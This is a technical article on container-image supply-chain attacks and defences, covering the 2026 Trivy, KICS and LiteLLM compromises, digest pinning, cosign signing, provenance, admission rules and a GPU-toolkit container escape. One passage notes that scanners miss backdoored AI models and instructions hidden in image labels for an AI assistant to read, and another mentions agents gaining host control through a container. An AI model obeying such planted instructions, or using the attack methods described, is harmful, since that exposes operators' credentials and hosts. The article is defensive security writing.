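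Look-alike names are an older problem. IT Brew's *With containers open for malware, app developers must keep a close eye* (2022) reported that the security company Sysdig had found malicious content in 1,652 of more than 250,000 Linux images on Docker Hub, or about 0.7%. Many were disguised as popular software, often with names one typo away from the real ones. *Cryptomining Supply-Chain Abuse on Docker Hub* (Morag, 2025) explains that these attacks work because developers tend to trust images without checking them and pipelines download them automatically.

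Publishers also leak credentials by leaving them inside images. Estimates of how often vary widely with what researchers count. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) cites a study of more than 337,000 public images and 8,000 private ones, in which 8.5% contained keys or other credentials. Kapelinski and colleagues ran a secret detector on Docker Hub's most-used images and got at least one match in 76.9% of them. But of 1,100 matches they checked, only three looked like working credentials. Most of the others were examples, test data or already public material.

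A real key in a public image is soon noticed. *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (Markovic, 2026) describes an experiment in which Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University published 300 decoy images on eight registries over four months. Each decoy was a copy of nginx, a popular web server, with working keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic hidden inside. The researchers did not advertise the images.

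In the first round they put 100 images on Docker Hub. Somebody used the first Amazon key 7.86 seconds after its image appeared. The median time was 51 seconds, and strangers had used every Amazon key within 15 minutes. Many of these first uses only tested whether the key worked, and about half of the internet addresses involved were never used for anything more. Some people went further and emptied the OpenAI and Anthropic accounts. In a later round, some of the AI keys had restricted permissions, and nobody spent money with those.

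The bots rarely ran the images. They seem to have watched a public list of new uploads, read each image's build history to guess which layers held credentials, and downloaded only those layers. Docker Hub's download counter lags by five or six minutes, so a publisher watching it would have learned of the first download too late. A publisher who finds a key in an image should revoke the key immediately, because deleting the image is unlikely to be fast enough.

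If a credential leaked in an image allows changes to software, an attacker may be able to use it to poison images. Binarly's *Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (2026) reports that a search of Docker Hub found 199 working credentials, 29 of them GitHub tokens. Two tokens without an expiry date were in public development images for the database projects Apache Doris and Apache Impala. Anyone who had these tokens could change source code or pipeline instructions wherever the tokens' owners had permission.

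### Pinning an image by its digest

A company can decide which images it accepts, even though it can't secure its suppliers' passwords. The first step is to choose the publisher. An engineer should start from a link on the project's own website, since a Docker Hub search may also show look-alikes. The Cloud Security Alliance describes Docker's Verified Publisher programme, in which software companies distribute signed images under a visible label. The label helps users avoid impostors, but it would help much less against an attacker who had stolen a labelled publisher's credentials.

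How the publisher builds its images also matters. Docker offers a version of Trivy that it builds from source instead of copying Aqua's compiled program, and this version was not affected by the March attack. Docker markets these images commercially, but the GitHub advisory supports the basic point, since it lists people who built Trivy from source among those unaffected.

The second step is to pin the image by writing its digest in the configuration file, alongside or instead of its tag. A computer that downloads a pinned image calculates the hash of what it receives and rejects anything that doesn't match the digest. An attacker with the publisher's password can point the tag to a different image, but can't make that image produce the same hash.

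The Trivy attack shows the difference between pulling an image by tag and by digest. Suppose two pipelines run Trivy every night at midnight UTC, each on a fresh machine with no stored copy of the image. One pulls the "latest" tag, and the other pulls the digest of version 0.69.3, the last clean release before the attack. The table applies Docker's timeline of the tag to both pipelines.

| Midnight at the start of | "latest" points to | Pipeline using the tag runs | Pipeline using the digest runs |
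|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March | 0.69.3 | Clean image | 0.69.3 |
| 20 March | Presumably 0.69.3, after Aqua's first clean-up | Clean image | 0.69.3 |
| 21 March | A malicious image | Malware | 0.69.3 |
| 22 March | A malicious image | Malware | 0.69.3 |
| 23 March | A malicious image | Malware | 0.69.3 |
| 24 March | 0.69.3 | Clean image | 0.69.3 |

The first pipeline runs malware three nights in a row, even though nobody has edited its configuration file. By 24 March it is running a clean image again, so an engineer checking it that day would see no sign of a problem. The second pipeline runs one image throughout. If Aqua had deleted that image, the pipeline would have stopped with an error, which is inconvenient but safe.

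The GitHub advisory lists only two periods when Trivy's images were dangerous, a few hours on 19 March and about ten hours from the afternoon of 22 March. Docker adds that the attacker moved the "latest" tag back to malicious content at 03:26 on 20 March. Docker runs the registry, so its record of the tag is probably better. A company relying only on the advisory would have considered the runs on 21 and 22 March safe.

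Pinning protects only what the digest covers. Some users of trivy-action had pinned it to a clean version from before 9 April 2025, but that version called a second component, setup-trivy, by a tag. The attacker had moved that tag too, so these users still ran malware. An engineer therefore has to pin the base image in the build recipe, the helper images that run tests and the ready-made steps in the pipeline, and check what each of them downloads.

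Some images also fetch code or data when they start. Tsoukaladelis, Perdisci and Nikiforakis (2025), in *Uncontained Danger*, call these remote dependencies and warn that each one gives an attacker an opportunity. The image's digest stays the same even if someone replaces the file it fetches. The safest remedy is to put the file in the image when building it. If that isn't possible, the program should check the hash of the fetched file before using the file.

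### Mirrors, delays and caches

The third step is to keep approved images in an internal registry, called a mirror, and have clusters and pipelines download only from there. An engineer copies each approved image into the mirror by digest. The company can then keep working even if the publisher deletes a release, and a developer who mistypes an image's name gets an error instead of a stranger's software.

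Many companies have a pull-through cache, which looks similar but offers much less protection. It fetches any image a user requests and keeps a copy to save time later. If someone requests a poisoned image, the cache downloads it and may keep serving it after the publisher has removed it.

A mirror is also a target, because an attacker who can write to it can poison everything the company runs. The registries in Trend Micro's scan were supposed to be private, and The Hacker News reports that the Quay flaws affected internal registries wherever an untrusted program could reach them. Clusters need only read access to the mirror, and only the process that copies approved images should be able to write to it. Configuration files should still name images by digest, so that clusters reject a replaced image even if someone breaks into the mirror.

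The fourth step is to wait before adopting a new release. The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 was available for about three hours, the two later Trivy images for about ten, and October's LiteLLM images for just over two and a half. A one-day wait would have avoided all of these. But Trivy's "latest" tag was unsafe for most of a period of just over three days, so a week is a safer wait for routine updates. Aqua adds new Trivy versions to its commercial product only after a delay and a security review, and it says the malicious release never reached that product.

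Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. It can be useful even if many companies do it, because discovery doesn't always depend on a victim's complaint. Docker found the KICS images by monitoring its registry. Waiting offers no protection against a poisoned image that goes unnoticed for months. Detection times in these cases may be short partly because quickly discovered attacks are easier to study.

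The fifth step, after a publisher announces a compromise, is to find and delete every stored copy of the bad image on cluster machines, pipeline machines, mirrors and caches. Docker warns that downloading a clean version does not remove a bad one already stored. Under Kubernetes' default rules for stored copies, a machine that downloaded the malicious KICS 2.1.20 could keep running it after Docker restored the tag.

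Engineers should search by digest, since the tag may now point to a clean image. One release can have several digests, because publishers often build a separate image for each type of processor and an index that lists them, each with its own digest. The GitHub advisory gives one digest for the 0.69.4 tag and others for individual processor types, so searching for only the first might miss some copies.

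Images that developers built on top of the bad one are harder to find because adding a layer produces a new digest, so engineers have to search for the bad layers inside other images. *From Hypervisor to Container* describes ZeroDVS, a research tool that records which images came from which parents, so that engineers can trace a problem in a base image to everything built on it. A company that keeps such records before an attack will have much less to search afterwards.

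Deleting the poisoned image doesn't recover anything the malware has already sent out, so every credential the image could reach needs replacing. Docker advises revoking all the old credentials before issuing any new ones, and Aqua's experience in March shows why that order matters. Systems will stop working for a while, which is probably why companies are tempted to replace credentials gradually.

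### The cost of staying still

A pinned image doesn't receive security fixes. If someone discovers a flaw in one of its libraries, the publisher may release a corrected image the same day, but the pinned configuration will keep pulling the flawed one. A company that never updates its pins is protected from sudden changes, but its images slowly accumulate known weaknesses.

Adding a waiting period makes this worse. Companies can run the Quay registry itself from a container image, and one that waited a week to install November's fix would have left its registry open to takeover for a week after the flaw became public. That is a far greater risk than the small chance that Red Hat's fix was malicious.

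A sensible policy lets urgent fixes through faster. A program can check for new releases every day and propose each new digest, and an engineer can approve serious security fixes immediately and let routine updates wait. The engineer should confirm the release somewhere other than the registry, such as the project's source repository or the publisher's security notices. That check would have exposed Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, which had no matching release on GitHub. An attacker can still fool the engineer, particularly if the attacker also controls the publisher's source repository and describes the malicious release as an urgent fix.

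A company can also pin a bad image. If an engineer had looked up the digest behind Trivy's "latest" tag on 21 March and pinned it, the company would have kept requesting the malicious image even after users of the tag got a clean one again on 23 March. An internal mirror might have kept supplying the malicious image.

GitHub's "Immutable" label could have misled users in a similar way during the same attack. Aqua found the label beside the poisoned trivy-action tags and suspects that the attacker deliberately locked the tags after moving them. The label meant only that the malicious version would be difficult to change, but a user might have taken it as a sign of safety.

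An engineer cannot tell from a digest who built the image or from what source code, so they need other evidence before choosing which digest to pin.

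## Checking an image before it is allowed to run

Before pinning an image's digest, an engineer can gather five kinds of evidence about the image. A vulnerability scan shows whether it contains software with known flaws. Malware analysis looks for code that does something harmful. A signature identifies who published the image. Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build system that produced it. A bill of materials lists its contents. A clean vulnerability scan does not show that an image is genuine, but the two are easy to confuse because one product often performs several of these checks.

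### Known flaws, and how far scanners agree

A vulnerability scanner mostly works by comparing the software package versions in an image with a database of published flaws. It finds the packages and their versions by reading the image's layers, without running the software.

Kapelinski and colleagues used their crawl of Docker Hub to measure what such scanners find. They could not scan millions of images, so they ranked them by how many downloads a flaw in each one would affect. They called this score exposure:

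exposure = the image's own downloads + the downloads of every image credited to it

To avoid counting downloads twice, they credited each image's downloads to the most downloaded image among itself and its ancestors. Suppose a web server image builds on a Python image, which builds on Debian, and Debian has the most downloads of the three. The web server's downloads count only towards Debian's score.

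The researchers used six open-source scanners to check the latest image from each of the 52,895 highest-scoring repositories, which account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads. Syft lists an image's software. Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner look for known flaws, each with a different database. Dockle checks for unsafe settings, and TruffleHog looks for passwords and keys.

At least one scanner found a known flaw in 96.3% of the images and a critical flaw in 93.4%, so a company that refused every image with a critical flaw would reject almost all of them. These findings are database matches, however, and the researchers did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. An image's popularity was almost unrelated to its number of flaws (the correlation with downloads was −0.01), but recently updated images had fewer. Those updated within the past year had a median of 414 findings, compared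 with 1,085 for older ones.

The three vulnerability scanners reported 80.7 million distinct combinations of a flaw and a package. All three agreed on only 2.7% of them, and 66.8% came from a single scanner. The best scanner found 66.9% of the total.

Part of the disagreement arose because Trivy failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel copies of it competed for the same cache. But if the scanners would have agreed equally often on those images, fixing the failures would raise the agreement rate from 2.7% to only about 3.4%. Some databases may also use different names for the same flaw or package, which would make agreement look rarer than it is. The total includes every reported flaw, so a scanner that raises many false alarms looks more thorough. Kapelinski and colleagues' advice to use at least two scanners with different databases is still sensible, because a flaw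 missing from one database may be in the other.

Dockle flagged unsafe settings in 51,853 images, or 98.0%, but 51,847 of them failed a check for Docker Content Trust, an older signing system that Docker is shutting down on 8 December 2026. The 98.0% figure is therefore less informative than it looks. Other results matter more. In 79.1% of images, nobody had set up a dedicated user account, so the program runs with administrator rights inside the container by default. Dockle also reported a possible credential in a setting or file in 19.5% of images.

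### Looking for malicious code

A poisoned image may have no known flaws. Docker points out that a vulnerability scanner would have had no reason to flag the malicious Trivy images, because the attacker used stolen credentials rather than a bug in Trivy. Testing the programs would not have helped much either, since the poisoned versions of Trivy and KICS still worked as scanners.

Malware analysis looks for the harmful code itself, most simply by searching a program for traces of known malware. *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* (Sharma, 2026) describes extracting the program from the Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 images and finding the attacker's web address with an ordinary text search. The security company Socket found the same address and file names that the malware used.

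These searches were easy because researchers had learned the address from the attack three days earlier. An automated search on 19 March, when version 0.69.4 came out, would not have had the address on its list. A careful person might still have noticed a misspelling of Aqua's domain inside Aqua's own program.

An analyst can also run the program and watch what it does. Sharma's company, StepSecurity, sells a tool that records which internet addresses each step of a pipeline contacts and flags any new ones. It flagged the poisoned trivy-action in several open-source projects. One of them, k8gb, had pinned the action, but an update tool proposed changing the pin to the malicious version. The project's pipeline then ran the malware while testing that change.

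The malware was already running next to the pipeline's credentials when the tool raised an alarm. A company can look for the same behaviour more safely by first running each new image on an isolated machine with fake credentials. This test can miss malware that stays inactive until it finds something worth stealing.

Estimates of how many images are malicious vary widely. Kapelinski and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 42 among 2.2 million Docker Hub images. Sysdig counted 1,652 in about 250,000, a rate roughly 350 times as high. The studies covered different images and probably defined "malicious" differently, so neither gives a reliable rate for Docker Hub as a whole.

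### Listing what is inside

A bill of materials lists the software components in an image, usually with their versions. Syft can make one from a finished image. The images in Kapelinski and colleagues' study had a median of 205 components.

A bill of materials is most useful after someone announces a problem. A company that keeps one for every image can search those lists for a compromised library instead of opening thousands of images. *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), an essay on software signing, describes a tool called GUAC that combines such lists with build records so that engineers can look up everything a flaw affects.

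A bill of materials would probably not have exposed the malicious Trivy release. According to *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), the attacker's build downloaded four source files and compiled them as part of Trivy itself. The list of outside libraries could therefore have looked much the same as before.

The lists can also be incomplete. A tool that relies on package managers' records may miss a program that a developer copied into the image by hand. *ORCA* (2025) examines 600 popular images for such gaps between their contents and what the tools can identify.

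### How cosign signs and checks an image

A signature shows who released an image and that nobody has changed it since. Publishers have traditionally signed with a private key that they keep for years, so anyone who steals it can sign malware in their name. Trivy's pipeline still signed its Linux packages with such a key. Proulx found that each release build wrote the key to disk unencrypted, and that Aqua had used the same key since 2019. The attacker's code ran inside one of those builds, so Proulx advises treating the key as stolen.

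Sigstore, a public signing service, removes the need to keep a key. Its tool for container images is cosign. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) calls the method "keyless signing", although a key does exist for a few minutes. When a build pipeline on GitHub signs an image, the process goes as follows:

1. cosign creates a new pair of keys, a private one for signing and a public one for checking the signature.
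2. GitHub gives the pipeline a short-lived token that identifies the repository and the workflow, which is the file of build instructions that the pipeline is following.
3. Sigstore's certificate service, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that workflow. The certificate is valid for ten minutes.
4. cosign signs the image's digest with the private key.
5. cosign adds the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log whose past entries nobody can change unnoticed, and throws the private key away.

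To check the image, a user tells cosign which identity they expect the signer to have. The tool then confirms that the signature matches the image's digest, that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature is in the log and that the certificate names the expected identity.

Leaving out the identity would make the check almost useless, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature in their own name. The identity should also be as narrow as possible. The command in Trivy's *Signature Verification* accepts only workflows in Trivy's repository. The one in GitHub's advisory accepts any Aqua repository, so an attacker who controlled a minor Aqua project could pass the check.

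The log is also useful after an attack. *Signing is for the bad days* gives the example of Ultralytics, an AI software project whose Python packages attackers poisoned. The log showed that the first malicious packages had come from the project's real workflow. That ruled out a stolen upload token and led investigators to a poisoned cache in the build pipeline.

### Whether the malicious Trivy release had a valid signature

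The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 is a good example of the limits of signatures, because it came out of Trivy's official pipeline and almost certainly had a valid one.

Trivy signs all its programs and container images with cosign, according to its documentation. GitHub's advisory lists the digests of the malicious 0.69.4 images, with one entry labelled "0.69.4-signature". The advisory also tells users verifying the older version 0.69.2 to confirm that its signatures date from 1 March, before the attack. This extra step suggests that the malicious release passed the ordinary signature check.

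The evidence is indirect, because the advisory does not state that anyone verified the signature on 0.69.4. The attacker could have accidentally broken the signing step when changing the pipeline's instructions. But the attacker did not need to forge anything, because the altered instructions ran under the workflow's real identity and Fulcio could not detect that an intruder had written them.

The advisory does not mention whether 0.69.4 had provenance. If the pipeline produced any, it would probably have named the correct repository and workflow.

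The attacker uploaded versions 0.69.5 and 0.69.6 with a stolen password instead of through the pipeline. The advisory lists no signatures for them, so users who required a signature from Trivy's workflow should have been safe from both.

Signing can therefore stop an attacker who has stolen only the password for uploading images, but it offers little protection against one who controls the publisher's pipeline. The problem is older than Sigstore. *Software Supply Chain Smells* (2026) cites the poisoned version of CCleaner, a clean-up program for PCs, which was signed with a certificate that was valid at the time.

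### Provenance and the SLSA levels

Provenance gives more detail than a signature, but its value depends on how well the build system protects itself. SLSA, an industry standard, grades this protection in levels. At Build Level 1, a record of the build exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service produces and signs the record. At Level 3, the service must also prevent builds from affecting one another or reaching the key that signs the records.

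An attack on TanStack, a group of code libraries for web developers, shows why isolation matters. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains how an attacker published 84 malicious TanStack packages on 11 May 2026. The attacker proposed a change to the project, and a pipeline ran the proposed code with the project's privileges. That code poisoned a cache of downloaded files. When the official release pipeline later used the cache, the malicious code ran there, took the pipeline's identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages.

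Each compromised TanStack package had valid provenance with the correct repository, workflow and branch. StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, described the provenance as SLSA Build Level 3. The SLSA project disagrees, because a Level 3 build system would have kept the poisoned cache out of the release build. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. A user who sees a "Level 3" label should therefore ask who checked that the build system meets that level.

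Even real Level 3 isolation would probably not have stopped Trivy 0.69.4. The attacker had rewritten the instructions for the release build itself, so they did not need to interfere from another build. An isolated system would have followed those instructions and recorded the result accurately.

A check on the source code would have had a better chance. SLSA's newest version also covers how a change got into the source repository, including whether anyone reviewed it. Proulx found that the commit behind Trivy 0.69.4 was unsigned and did not belong to any branch. A rule that accepted only reviewed commits from the main branch should have rejected it. An attacker with enough access could switch off the review requirement first, as happened at LiteLLM in October, but that would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

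Compiling the software independently from source would also have helped. Homebrew, which distributes software for Macs, compiled its own copy of Trivy 0.69.4 from the published source. The malicious files were never in that source, so Homebrew's copy was clean. Proulx first reported that Homebrew had distributed the malware but later corrected this.

*Signing is for the bad days* recommends in-toto, a system that can detect files that appear partway through a build. The project's owner lists the steps in the pipeline, and each step signs a record of the files it received and produced. A user can then check that the files going into the compiler are the ones that came out of the repository. In Trivy's case, the files did not match. But the attacker controlled the pipeline that would have made these records, so the check would have been reliable only if a separate machine had made some of them.

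### An admission rule in plain words

This evidence helps only if it is checked. A company can make the checks compulsory with admission control, which makes a cluster refuse to start any image that breaks a rule. Attested Delivery's *Enforce at Admission, Not by Convention* argues that checks in the build pipeline are not enough, because an engineer fixing an emergency may start an image by hand, bypassing those checks. Kyverno, a tool for writing admission rules in Kubernetes, has had a stable rule type for checking signatures and provenance since February 2026.

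Suppose a company called Example builds its payments program from a GitHub repository named example/payments. Its rule might read as follows:

A payments image should start only if its digest, looked up beforehand, passes three checks. The digest must have a valid signature that appears in Sigstore's public log. The signer must be the release workflow in example/payments, running on the main branch, with its identity confirmed by GitHub. Signed provenance for the same digest must name example/payments as the source and GitHub's own machines as the builder. If a check fails or cannot finish, the image should not start. No other image should start unless it has a rule of its own.

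The rule uses the digest throughout so that nobody can swap the image by moving a tag between the check and the download. Without the rule's last sentence, an attacker could avoid the checks by renaming an image.

With this rule, the cluster would refuse an image that a developer built on a laptop or that an intruder uploaded with a stolen registry password. It would still accept a malicious image if the intruder got a change into the main branch and the release workflow built the image from it.

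*Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a similar rule. The rule blocks unsigned images and unauthorised signers, but it blocks a stolen identity only if that identity is not on the approved list. Every name on the list is another account an attacker could steal, so the list should be short. The analysis assumes that the certificate service's own key is safe and that independent auditors watch the log.

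Many outside images have no signature or provenance. Example can still use them if it approves and signs each one when copying it into the company's mirror. That signature shows only that Example approved the image, so its reliability depends on how carefully Example reviewed it.

Some images will fail the check even though nobody has tampered with them. Signatures and provenance are stored next to an image in the registry, and Attested Delivery's *Supply-Chain Hazards That Got Real in 2026* (2026) warns that an ordinary copy can leave them behind. The cluster will then reject a good image. An outdated copy of cosign can also cause failures, because a new version of Sigstore's log, released in October 2025, requires cosign 2.6.0 or later. Before enforcing the rule, Example should test it in a mode that only reports failures. Otherwise, engineers may switch it off the first time it blocks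 something urgent.

The checking software can also have bugs. Docker's vulnerability database describes a flaw that made cosign accept unrelated log entries as proof of a signature. An attacker with a stolen identity could have used this flaw to hide a signature from anyone watching the log. *CVE-2026-39395 trivy* (Nair, 2026) describes a separate flaw in how cosign checked attestations, the signed statements that carry provenance.

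Admission control covers only the containers a cluster starts. Companies often run scanners such as Trivy and KICS in build pipelines, where a cluster's admission rule may not apply. A pipeline therefore needs its own step that verifies each outside image with cosign before running it.

### The 2026 compromises against each check

The table compares the poisoned images of 2026 with the five checks. Most entries are inferences from how the attacker made each image, because nobody is known to have run every check at the time. The signature and provenance columns apply if the publisher normally provides both and the user has a rule naming the publisher's own workflow and repository.

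| Image | Vulnerability scan | Malware analysis | Signature | Provenance | Bill of materials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4, March | Misses it | Could reveal the new outside connection | Almost certainly passes | Probably passes | Probably looks normal |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, March | Misses it | Finds an address known from 0.69.4 | Should fail | Should fail | Probably looks normal |
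| KICS, April | Misses it | Could reveal the new outside connection | Should fail | Fails, names another repository | Probably looks normal |
| LiteLLM, October | Misses it | Could reveal the theft of credentials | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably looks normal |

Signature and provenance checks work well against the images that attackers uploaded with stolen Docker Hub passwords. They fail for Trivy 0.69.4 and LiteLLM, where the attackers used the publishers' own release systems. Malware analysis might catch the attack in every row, but only if the malware behaves maliciously during the test.

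Provenance is known to have helped only in the KICS case, where Docker's reviewers saw that the provenance record named an unfamiliar repository. A more careful attacker could have left the record out, so a rule should also reject images that have no provenance.

### How many publishers sign and how many users check

Signing is fairly common, but few companies do it consistently. A 2026 survey by Red Hat, which sells Kubernetes software, found that about half of organisations had introduced image signing. In DigiCert's *The State of Software Supply Chain Security 2026* (2026), fewer than one in five respondents said they "always" sign container images. DigiCert sells signing products and has a reason to stress the gap, but the two results are compatible, since a company may sign its main product and nothing else.

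Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its public release in 2021, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing*. The number of publishers using it could be much smaller, because a single image can have several entries in Sigstore's log. The image for Trivy version 0.69.2, for example, has six.

It is harder to find out how many users check signatures, because a user can verify an image without the publisher or registry knowing. The clearest figure comes from the old Docker Content Trust system, which checked signatures during the download. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05% of image downloads from Docker Hub used it, although the system had been available for ten years. Some of the other users may have moved to cosign, so the figure may understate how many check signatures today. Users had to switch Docker Content Trust on themselves, and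 its low use suggests that verification will remain rare wherever it is optional.

### Poisoned scanners, model files and late downloads

A scanner needs to read the images and code it checks, but companies often give it much more access. Docker notes that some common ways of running the Trivy scanner in a container also give it control of the Docker software on the host computer. A poisoned scanner can use that control to take over the machine. Companies should put scanners through the same checks as any other outside image, and should not let a scanner approve its own updates.

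AI models inside images are a particular gap. The six scanners that Kapelinski and colleagues used cover software lists, known flaws, unsafe settings and secrets. None of these checks would show that someone had altered a model to give harmful answers in certain situations, and none is designed to find instructions hidden in an image's labels for an AI assistant to read. A signature does cover the model file, because the file is part of what the digest identifies. It can show that the model is the one the publisher released, but the publisher may have downloaded a poisoned model. An engineer should therefore ask for a signature or trusted hash from whoever trained the model, as well as from whoever built the image.

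None of the checks in this section cover software that a container installs after it starts. For example, an approved image might contain a start-up script that installs the newest version of LiteLLM. The image's digest, signature and provenance would all have been correct on the afternoon of 21 October, and the container would still have installed malware. An engineer can find many such images by starting images on a test machine without an internet connection and seeing which fail. Adding the missing software during the build means that scanners can check it and the signature covers it.

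## Limiting what a poisoned image can reach

The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 would probably have passed a signature check, and an approved container can still install malware after it starts. So a company should assume that malicious code will one day run in one of its containers, and limit in advance what that code could steal.

### What malware finds in an ordinary container

Kubernetes runs containers in units called pods, most of which hold one program. It places each pod on one of the cluster's computers, called nodes. Malware in a container can usually read every file in the image and any outside directory that an engineer has connected to the container, such as one holding an AI model. It can also read environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Many teams put database passwords there. According to Docker, the malware in the poisoned Trivy images searched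 for environment variables and saved logins to image registries.

By default, Kubernetes also gives each pod a credential, called a service account token, that a program can use to send commands to the cluster. AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a guide to Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, shows that the default account can only read general information about the cluster and that its token lasts an hour. The token becomes dangerous when an engineer gives the account more rights, because every pod that uses the account gets them.

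Cloud credentials are usually worth more. A pod can request them from the metadata service, as Zealot did. According to Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)*, every pod on Azure's Kubernetes service can reach the metadata service by default. Trend Micro describes the same default on Google's Kubernetes service, unless an administrator turns on a protected replacement for the metadata service. On Amazon's Kubernetes service, a pod with its own cloud account can also use the node's account, and AWS warns that the pod may be able to get the credentials of other pods on the same node.

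Kubernetes also allows all connections into and out of a pod until someone writes a rule against them, as Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes* explains. Malware in a container that resizes photographs can therefore try to connect to the payroll database, and can send whatever it finds to any address on the internet.

### Credentials out of the cluster in 86 seconds

In *Breached in 86 seconds*, Sharma and Sedai of Microsoft (2026) reconstruct an intrusion from activity records of Azure's Kubernetes service. A malicious software package arrived in a container running an AI model, and 86 seconds later credentials had left the cluster. The attacker used no known software flaw and did not break out of the container.

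The entry point was a package the container installed while running, not a poisoned image. But the same code inside an image would have found the same credentials.

Sharma and Sedai argue that containers running AI models are unusually valuable to an attacker, partly because they hold so many credentials. A single pod may hold a token for the cluster, credentials for the build pipeline and the store of AI models, and an identity with permissions in the cloud account. An intruder in an ordinary web server might have to break into several machines to collect all three. Many of these identities serve no purpose, since 51% of the workload identities Microsoft observed in production were completely inactive.

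Another reason is that the normal behaviour of AI programs resembles an attack. They install packages at start-up thousands of times a day, so security teams have learned to ignore these installations. They also call the metadata service for legitimate purposes, and a malicious call uses the same address and headers. Almost every pipeline that Sharma and Sedai analysed loaded model files without scanning them, although some model formats can run code when opened.

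Privileged mode removes most of the barriers between a container and its host, so malware in a privileged container often controls the node without having to escape. Sharma and Sedai describe nodes with GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, as "running privileged by architectural necessity", but most programs on them probably don't need privileged mode. According to Edera's *I Looked at the GPU Stack at KubeCon*, a GPU container normally receives the GPU's device files, permission to use them and NVIDIA's driver libraries, which is much less access than privileged mode gives. Software that installs drivers on a node may need more, but a program that only runs a model usually doesn't.

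The article doesn't name the victim or date the intrusion, so outsiders can't verify the 86-second figure. It also doesn't say whether an AI directed the intrusion. The speed isn't evidence that one did, because a short script could collect and send three credentials in less time. Either way, a person who reads an alert two minutes later can only clean up, so limits on a container have to be in place before the container starts.

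### Why the Docker socket amounts to control of the host

The Docker daemon is a background program that starts and manages containers. It normally runs as root, the Linux administrator account, which has full control of the machine. Other programs send the daemon commands through a file, the Docker socket. Some scanners and build tools work with other images and containers, so engineers make the socket available inside those tools' containers.

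Any program that can use the Docker socket can make the daemon start another container and choose which of the host's directories that container can access. According to Docker's documentation, this can include the host's entire disk, with permission to change every file on it. A poisoned scanner with access to the socket can therefore take over its host without exploiting a software flaw. The agents at Hugging Face gained control of a host through a container that had the same kind of access to the host's disk.

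Making the socket read-only does not help, because that protects only the file, and the daemon still accepts commands sent through it. Docker told users who had run a poisoned Trivy image with the socket available to treat the whole host as compromised. The safest choice is not to share the socket. A scanner can usually download an image from the registry and read it without the daemon. Docker also has a "rootless" mode, in which the daemon runs as an ordinary user and can do less damage, but an administrator has to turn it on.

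### Escape through NVIDIA's toolkit

A container escape happens when code inside a container gains unauthorized control of the host. This is possible because all the containers on a host share one kernel, the core of the operating system, which gives each container a restricted view of files, programs and networks. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that sets up containers, can let code bypass those restrictions.

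In 2025 the flaw was in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs. The security company Wiz found the flaw and reported it that May at a hacking contest in Berlin. It became CVE-2025-23266, and Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains how it worked.

When a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host as root to prepare the driver. The helper inherited environment variables from the container's image, and one Linux variable makes a program load extra code when it starts. The helper's working directory was also in the container's file system, so an image could supply both the malicious code and the setting that made the helper load it. The code then ran on the host with the helper's root privileges.

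The general mistake was to let a trusted program take settings from an untrusted image, which made some of the usual precautions irrelevant. The malicious code ran before the container's own program did, so restricting that program's rights didn't help. The attack also worked on hosts that couldn't be reached from the internet, as long as they started the malicious image.

Wiz considered the danger greatest at cloud services that let customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines, where one customer could have reached the data and models of all the others on the same machine. Research centres were also exposed, and EGI's notice *NVIDIA Container Toolkit vulnerability* (2025) gave a network of European computing sites a week to patch the toolkit, remove it or apply a workaround.

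NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit, and anyone who could not update could switch off the affected helper. Many clusters get the toolkit through another NVIDIA product, the GPU Operator. TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* gives 25.3.1 as the Operator's fixed version, but Wiz lists 25.3.1 as still vulnerable, so administrators should check the version of the toolkit itself. The American cybersecurity agency CISA found no exploitation in an assessment dated 18 July 2025, which is included in MITRE's public record of the flaw. Wiz had published the details only a day earlier, so the assessment is little evidence of what happened later.

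Similar flaws keep appearing in the toolkit. Wiz disclosed one in 2024, and Tenable lists another that let a specially made image reach the host's files. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes a further flaw, which affected versions up to 1.19.0. It became public on 1 July 2026, and AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) dates the fix for Amazon Linux to 20 July. Companies that rely only on the container boundary should expect to be exposed for a few weeks every so often.

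### What each control buys, and its cost for GPU work

Banning privileged mode comes first because the other controls depend on it. For example, Microsoft blocks access to the metadata service with firewall rules on the node, but warns that anyone with a command line on that node can change them. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* are ready-made rules that a cluster can enforce. Their "baseline" level forbids privileged containers and direct use of the host's network.

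A program that runs a model should work under these rules. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime lets me give an AI agent GPU access* states that adding a GPU to the company's own sandbox leaves its restrictions on files, networking and user rights unchanged. Driver installers need an exception, which an engineer can confine to a separate part of the cluster. Large training jobs may be harder to run under the rules, because they often use the host's network to move data quickly between GPUs.

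A read-only file system stops a running container from changing its own files. It does little against a poisoned image, since the malware is already there when the container starts. It is more useful against an attack like the one Microsoft reconstructed, because it would have made an ordinary package installation fail. The restriction is harder to apply to AI programs than to most others, since they often store downloaded models and compiled GPU code on disk. An engineer has to give them a writable directory for those files, and malware can use that directory too.

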